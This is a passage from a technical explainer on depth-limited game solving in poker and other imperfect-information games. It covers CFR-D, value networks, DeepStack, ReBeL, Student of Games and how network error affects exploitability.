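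CFR-D returns an average strategy for the trunk and a list of values for each subgame. When a program later needs a strategy inside a subgame, it uses the opponent's values for that subgame as the fixed payoffs in the re-solving game.

### Why the values must be right at zero own reach

CFR's proof that local regrets control the regret of a whole strategy also covers CFR-D, except that it stops at the subgame roots. For any comparison strategy s, player 1's total regret is then a sum over trunk infosets plus

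Σ_J P₁ˢ(J) × D(J)

where J runs over player 1's infosets at the subgame roots and D(J) is the total that player 1 could have gained by playing differently from J onwards. If this gain is at most ε in every iteration and at every J, then D(J) is at most Tε. Dividing by T gives the bound of Burch and colleagues:

R₁/T ≤ Δ × |I_T| × √|A| / √T + N × ε

Here |I_T| is the number of infosets in the trunk and N is the number at the subgame roots. The first term shrinks as the trunk solver runs longer, but the second does not.

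As in the CFR proof, the weight is the player's own reach under s. Since s may enter with B every time, the gain at B counts in full even if player 1 has never entered with it. If the subgame solver returns a value of 0.125 for B when 0.25 is achievable, as an untrained mixture of L and R did earlier, ε is 0.125 and extra trunk iterations do not help. The subgame solutions must therefore be counterfactually optimal.

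Solving the subgames repeatedly also takes a lot of time. CFR needs on the order of 1/ε² iterations for an error of ε. CFR-D runs that many in the trunk, and during each one it runs that many again in every subgame. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes about 10,000 times as much work, compared with 100 times for ordinary CFR. In Leduc hold'em, Burch and colleagues used between 100 and 12,800 iterations per subgame. More subgame iterations lowered exploitability until errors from the trunk and the final re-solving kept it from falling further.

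### Replacing the subgame solve with a value network

A value network is a neural network that estimates the result of solving a subgame. It takes the public state and both players' ranges as input, and outputs a value for each hand each player could hold. Once trained, it replaces thousands of CFR iterations with one calculation.

For the small game we can write down the function that such a network would have to learn. If player 2's range is x for X and y for Y, player 1's counterfactual value with either card is

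v₁ = max(0, x − 0.25y)

This gives 0.375 and 0 for the two iterations above. If player 1's range is a for A and b for B, and L has probability ℓ, then player 2's values are −(a + b)ℓ with X and 0.25(a + b)ℓ with Y. In the solution, ℓ is 1 when x > 0.25y and 0 when x < 0.25y.

Player 2's values therefore jump when x crosses 0.25y, and at that point any ℓ is a solution. A smooth network can only approximate the jump, and its training examples may contain different answers for nearly identical ranges. Kovařík and colleagues show that even universally optimal values need not be unique. A network trained on two valid answers will tend towards their average, which in the small game is also valid because it corresponds to an intermediate ℓ. They leave open whether the average of two counterfactually optimal value functions is always counterfactually optimal, although they met no practical difficulty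 from it.

If the network returns infoset values, the solver multiplies each one by its counterfactual reach before using it in the trunk. In the first iteration above, the infoset value with A is 1.5 and the counterfactual reach is 0.25, which gives 0.375. Both factors can change in every iteration, so the solver has to recompute the ranges, query the network again and multiply by the new counterfactual reach each time.

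### DeepStack's networks

DeepStack was the first program to use this method in a large poker game. It looks ahead to the end of the current betting round and queries a network for the values there. Moravčík and colleagues trained one network for positions just after the flop and another for positions just after the turn. Each has seven hidden layers of 500 units. To shrink the input, the program groups a player's hands into 1,000 buckets and gives the network the probability of each bucket and the pot size. The network outputs a value for each individual hand as a fraction of the pot.

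The two players' values, weighted by their ranges, should add up to zero, but a network's estimates may not. DeepStack subtracts half of the error from every value. For example, if the weighted averages are 0.10 for player 1 and −0.06 for player 2, the error is 0.04. Subtracting 0.02 from all values changes the averages to 0.08 and −0.08. This correction is built into the network, so training takes it into account.

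The training ranges had to cover the ranges that could arise during a CFR solve, including those produced by the odd strategies of early iterations. Moravčík and colleagues generated them with a procedure that sorts the hands by strength, divides the total probability at random between the weaker and stronger halves, and repeats the division within each half until it reaches single hands. The resulting ranges can contain mostly strong hands, mostly weak hands, or a mixture.

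| Network | Solved games | How the targets were computed | Error in training | Error on new games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | 10 million | CFR+ to the end of the game | 0.016 | 0.026 |
| Flop | 1 million | CFR+ with the turn network at the depth limit | 0.008 | 0.034 |
| Before the flop | 10 million | Average of the flop network over all 22,100 flops | 0.000053 | 0.000055 |

The errors are average Huber losses relative to the pot. The Huber loss squares small errors but grows only linearly for large ones. The flop network had a lower loss than the turn network on its training games but a higher loss on new ones, probably because it had a tenth as many examples. Its targets also contain the turn network's errors, which the loss doesn't measure. But the losses may overstate the real error, because a network can be close to a different equilibrium from the one used as the target. Solving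 the turn games took over 175 years of processor-core time, while the flop games took half a year on one graphics processor.

DeepStack needs the third network because averaging over every flop in each iteration would be slow. It uses this network in the first 980 of its 1,000 pre-flop iterations and leaves those iterations out of the final averages. In the last 20, it queries the flop network for all 22,100 flops.

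### Continual re-solving

DeepStack solves a new lookahead tree each time it has to act, plays one action from the solution and discards the rest. It keeps only its own range and an upper bound on the opponent's counterfactual value with each hand. At the start, its range is uniform and the bounds are the values of being dealt each hand. Moravčík and colleagues give three rules for updating them:

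| Event | DeepStack's own range | Bounds on the opponent's values |
|---|---|---|
| DeepStack acts | Multiply each hand's entry by the probability of that action | Replace with the values computed for that action |
| Chance deals public cards | Set hands that contain those cards to zero | Replace with the values computed for those cards |
| The opponent acts | No change | No change |

DeepStack divides its range by the range's sum after each of its own actions. The bounds must stay on the same scale as the range.

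Although a bet usually reveals something about the opponent's hand, the last rule works because the bounds already cover the opponent's best action. Suppose that with some hand the opponent could get 0.5 by checking but only 0.2 by betting. If they bet, the bound stays at 0.5. DeepStack's next strategy may then make the bet worth up to 0.5, but a best response could already earn that much by checking, so exploitability does not rise.

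In the small game, suppose player 1's stored strategy enters with probability 1 when holding A and 0.25 when holding B, and plays L half the time. Before player 2 acts, their best counterfactual values are 0 with X, by stopping, and 0.15625 with Y, by continuing. These values remain the bounds after player 2 continues. Continuing earns player 2 −1.25ℓ with X and 0.3125ℓ with Y, where ℓ is the probability that player 1 plays L, so player 1 can choose any ℓ up to 0.5. The ordinary re-solving game used the value of continuing, −0.625, as the bound for X, so ℓ had to be exactly 0.5. The looser bound allows improvements, much as gifts do in reach subgame solving, but re-solving will not necessarily find them.

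DeepStack does not need the opponent's range because the re-solving game constructs one from the bounds, by letting the opponent choose which hands to enter with. This also lets it handle bets that were not in its previous tree without estimating how likely they were or replacing them with similar ones. For speed, it reuses an estimated opponent range for its first action in a round, but it does not have to update one from move to move.

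If DeepStack re-solves d times with T iterations each, Moravčík and colleagues prove that exploitability is at most

(d + 1) × k / √T + (2d + 1) × j × ε

where k and j depend on the game and how the solver divides it. Here ε bounds the network's total error over the opponent's infosets at a public state, measured from the nearest equilibrium. The initial solve adds one ε term. Each later solve adds two, one for errors at the new depth limit and one for errors in the bounds it inherits. More iterations reduce only the part that contains k.

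The version of DeepStack that played poker does not satisfy this theorem's conditions. Its search tree includes only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and going all-in, which limits the tree to about 10 million decision points. DeepStack also takes its bounds from self-play values, whereas the theorem uses the opponent's best-response values. In tests on smaller games, the self-play values generally led to less exploitable strategies. This may be because inexact solving gives the opponent a little extra at each step, and the self-play values, which are slightly too low, offset it.

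Moravčík and colleagues tested DeepStack against local best response, a program that is given its opponent's action probabilities, uses them to compute the opponent's range, and then looks for a good immediate action, assuming that nobody will bet again. It won at least 3,300 thousandths of a big blind per hand against each of three programs that used simplified versions of the game, but lost at least 350 per hand to DeepStack. A deeper search might still find weaknesses in DeepStack. DeepStack also won 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 44,852 hands against 33 professionals.

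### ReBeL and public beliefs

ReBeL, the program of Brown and colleagues, stores a range for the opponent. Its basic unit is a public belief state, which consists of the public state and a probability distribution over each player's private information. They explain it with a game in which each player has one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. Suppose only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, a player announces the probability of taking each action with each card, and the referee draws an action using the probabilities for the player's actual card. Everyone can then work out the probability that the player has each card, so the game has no private information left. Optimal play is the same as in the original game, provided that each player's strategy is common knowledge.

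A position in this game includes 104 probabilities and a move consists of 156, so trying moves one by one, as a chess program does, is impractical. ReBeL therefore solves a depth-limited subgame with CFR-D or a similar method and queries a value network at the leaves in every iteration.

ReBeL gets its training data from self-play instead of random ranges. After solving a subgame, it adds the average root values to the training data. It then picks an iteration at random, follows that iteration's strategies to a leaf and solves a new subgame from the beliefs there. One player occasionally makes random moves so that the network is also trained on positions the current strategies avoid. ReBeL draws from all iterations because the network must be accurate for the ranges that come up during a solve, not just for those of the final strategy.

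Even late in a solve, the current strategies may produce ranges far from the average. Brown and colleagues therefore introduce CFR-AVG, which computes the leaf beliefs from the average strategies so far. These settle down, so the network needs to be accurate over a smaller set of inputs. The difficulty is that regrets still require values for the current strategy. ReBeL estimates them as

t × v̄ᵗ − (t − 1) × v̄ᵗ⁻¹

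where v̄ᵗ is the network's output for the average strategies after t iterations. This recovers the newest term from two successive averages. It is exact if the values of individual histories stay the same, but in a depth-limited subgame they can change, and there is no proof that the shortcut converges. It did help in practice. In no-limit hold'em, a version of ReBeL trained with CFR-AVG beat the earlier champion program BabyTartanian8 by 9 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while one trained with CFR-D lost by 10.

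ReBeL's safety comes from how it chooses a strategy to play. It picks an iteration at random, assumes both players are using that iteration's strategies, and passes the resulting beliefs to the next subgame. It can do this because following one random iteration's strategy throughout gives the same results as following the average strategy.

Brown and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors in which any win or loss involving scissors counts double. The equilibrium is 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors. A program that moves second and solves against player 1's nearly exact average strategy may always play paper, which an opponent can exploit by always playing scissors. If it solves against player 1's strategy from a random iteration instead, each solve may still return a single move, but that move will be rock in about 40% of games. The opponent may know the algorithm, but must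 not know which iteration the program picked.

Under the resulting theorem, ReBeL approximates an equilibrium in expectation if the network is accurate. It requires no bounds on the opponent's values and no added entry decision. ReBeL may pick an early iteration with a poor strategy, so it uses a form of CFR that gives early iterations little weight. Brown and colleagues also argue that the constraints in earlier safe methods hurt practical performance. In the 2026 experiments of Kubíček and colleagues, a small forced entry probability removed much of that performance loss, so the argument is weaker than it was in 2020.

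ReBeL beat Slumbot, another champion program, by 45 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and beat the professional Dong Kim by 165 thousandths per hand over 7,500 hands. These matches do not measure exploitability, but it could be measured in four small versions of liar's dice. There, ReBeL with CFR-D had an exploitability of 0.015 to 0.024, compared with 0.001 to 0.002 for CFR on the full game with the same number of iterations. The ReBeL figures are upper bounds because they come from averaging a limited number of runs.

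### Student of Games

*Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2023) uses one algorithm to play chess, Go, no-limit hold'em and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a hidden player. The algorithm alternates between running CFR on the current search tree and adding new public states to it. At the leaves, a network takes both players' ranges and returns counterfactual values and a suggested strategy, which helps determine where the tree grows. Once a leaf has children, CFR computes its value from them instead of taking it from the network.

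The three programs use ranges as follows:

| | DeepStack | ReBeL | Student of Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of training ranges | Random generation | Leaves sampled during self-play | Network queries made during self-play |
| Strategy it plays | Average over iterations | Strategy of a random iteration | Average over iterations |
| What it keeps between moves | Own range and bounds on the opponent's values | Both players' beliefs | Own range and the opponent's values |
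| Basis for safety | Re-solving game | Hidden choice of iteration | Re-solving game |

Student of Games creates training targets by running a new search on positions where an earlier search queried its network. Like ReBeL, it concentrates training on ranges that come up during a solve. It beat Slumbot at poker and the strongest existing program at the board game Scotland Yard.

Value networks at a depth limit were still in use in 2026, for example in Li and Huang's real-time solver and in the larger tests by Kubíček and colleagues.

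### Letting the opponent choose a continuation

Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, avoid giving ranges to a value function. Instead, the opponent chooses one of several strategies for the rest of the game at the depth limit, while the player using the solver follows the blueprint. Kovařík and colleagues explain that this adds one decision below each history at the bottom of the trunk. The payoff after each choice is the expected result of playing the blueprint against that strategy from that history, which the program can compute in advance.

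Suppose player 2 is using the solver in the small game. After player 2 continues, player 1 chooses between "always L" and "always R". These are worth 4 and 0 to player 1 if player 2 holds X, and −1 and 0 if player 2 holds Y. These four values are fixed, but player 1 has to choose without seeing player 2's card, so the better option depends on player 2's range. Its counterfactual value is max(0, x − 0.25y), as in a full solve.

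Suppose the only continuation were to play L and R half the time each. The value would be (x − 0.25y)/2. With a range of 0 for X and 1 for Y, this is −0.125 instead of 0. Player 2 would expect to profit from continuing with Y because player 1 cannot switch to R in this model.

The trunk with its added decisions is an ordinary game with fixed payoffs, so any standard algorithm can solve it. Kovařík and colleagues restate the main theorem in terms of value functions. If the opponent can choose any pure strategy that is not dominated (never better and sometimes worse than another), the solution can be extended to a strategy no more exploitable than the blueprint that supplied the continuation. In practice the opponent chooses from perhaps ten strategies, so the solver may overlook mistakes that none of them would punish.

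Brown and colleagues also point out that the solver's running time grows in proportion to the number of strategies, and that the method needs good strategies produced beforehand without search. Even so, Pluribus used this method to beat elite professionals at poker with more than two players. In two-player hold'em, Modicum, the program from the 2018 paper, beat Slumbot by 11 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while ReBeL beat Slumbot by 45.

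### How network error affects exploitability

DeepStack's bound implies that a better network allows lower exploitability, but it does not show how accurate the network has to be. Kovařík and colleagues measured this in five-card Goofspiel, Leduc hold'em and oshi-zumo, a game in which players secretly bid coins. Exploitability can be computed exactly in all three games because they are small. To generate ranges and target values for training the network, they fixed random strategies in the trunk and ran 1,000 iterations of CFR+ below it. They saved copies of the network throughout training and ran 1,000 iterations of depth-limited CFR+ with each copy.

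Lower network error went with lower exploitability in all three games. A function that always returns the same value, used as a baseline, gave exploitabilities of 0.5 in Goofspiel, 0.7 in oshi-zumo and 0.2 in Leduc hold'em. Trained networks brought this below 0.01, about the same as CFR+ on the full game, once their average absolute error was below 0.01 and their largest error below 0.1. Exploitability was already low long before the network error stopped falling, so a solver can play well with a somewhat inaccurate network.

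Kovařík and colleagues also left one public state out of the training data and tested the network on that state. The largest error was 0.08 in Leduc hold'em, which has 87 public states at the depth limit, 0.1 in oshi-zumo, which has 17, and 2.6 in Goofspiel, which has nine. They attribute the difference to the share of the data they removed, and so expect generalising to an unseen state to be easier in large games, where each state is a small share of the data.

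The ranges that CFR passed to the network during a solve were quite different from the random ones used in training, but the network's errors on them were similar and the solver did about as well as CFR-D. But in a form of hold'em where the betting starts after the fourth public card, Brown and colleagues found that a network trained on random beliefs learned nothing useful. One trained through self-play was about as good as 125 iterations of CFR on the full game.

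The size of the ranges may explain the difference. In Leduc hold'em each player has only three possible cards at a public state, so random ranges can cover most of the possibilities. In the larger game each player has more than a thousand possible hands, and ReBeL's network received a separate probability for each. DeepStack succeeded with random ranges in hold'em, but its generator took hand strength into account, and it grouped hands into buckets to make the input smaller.
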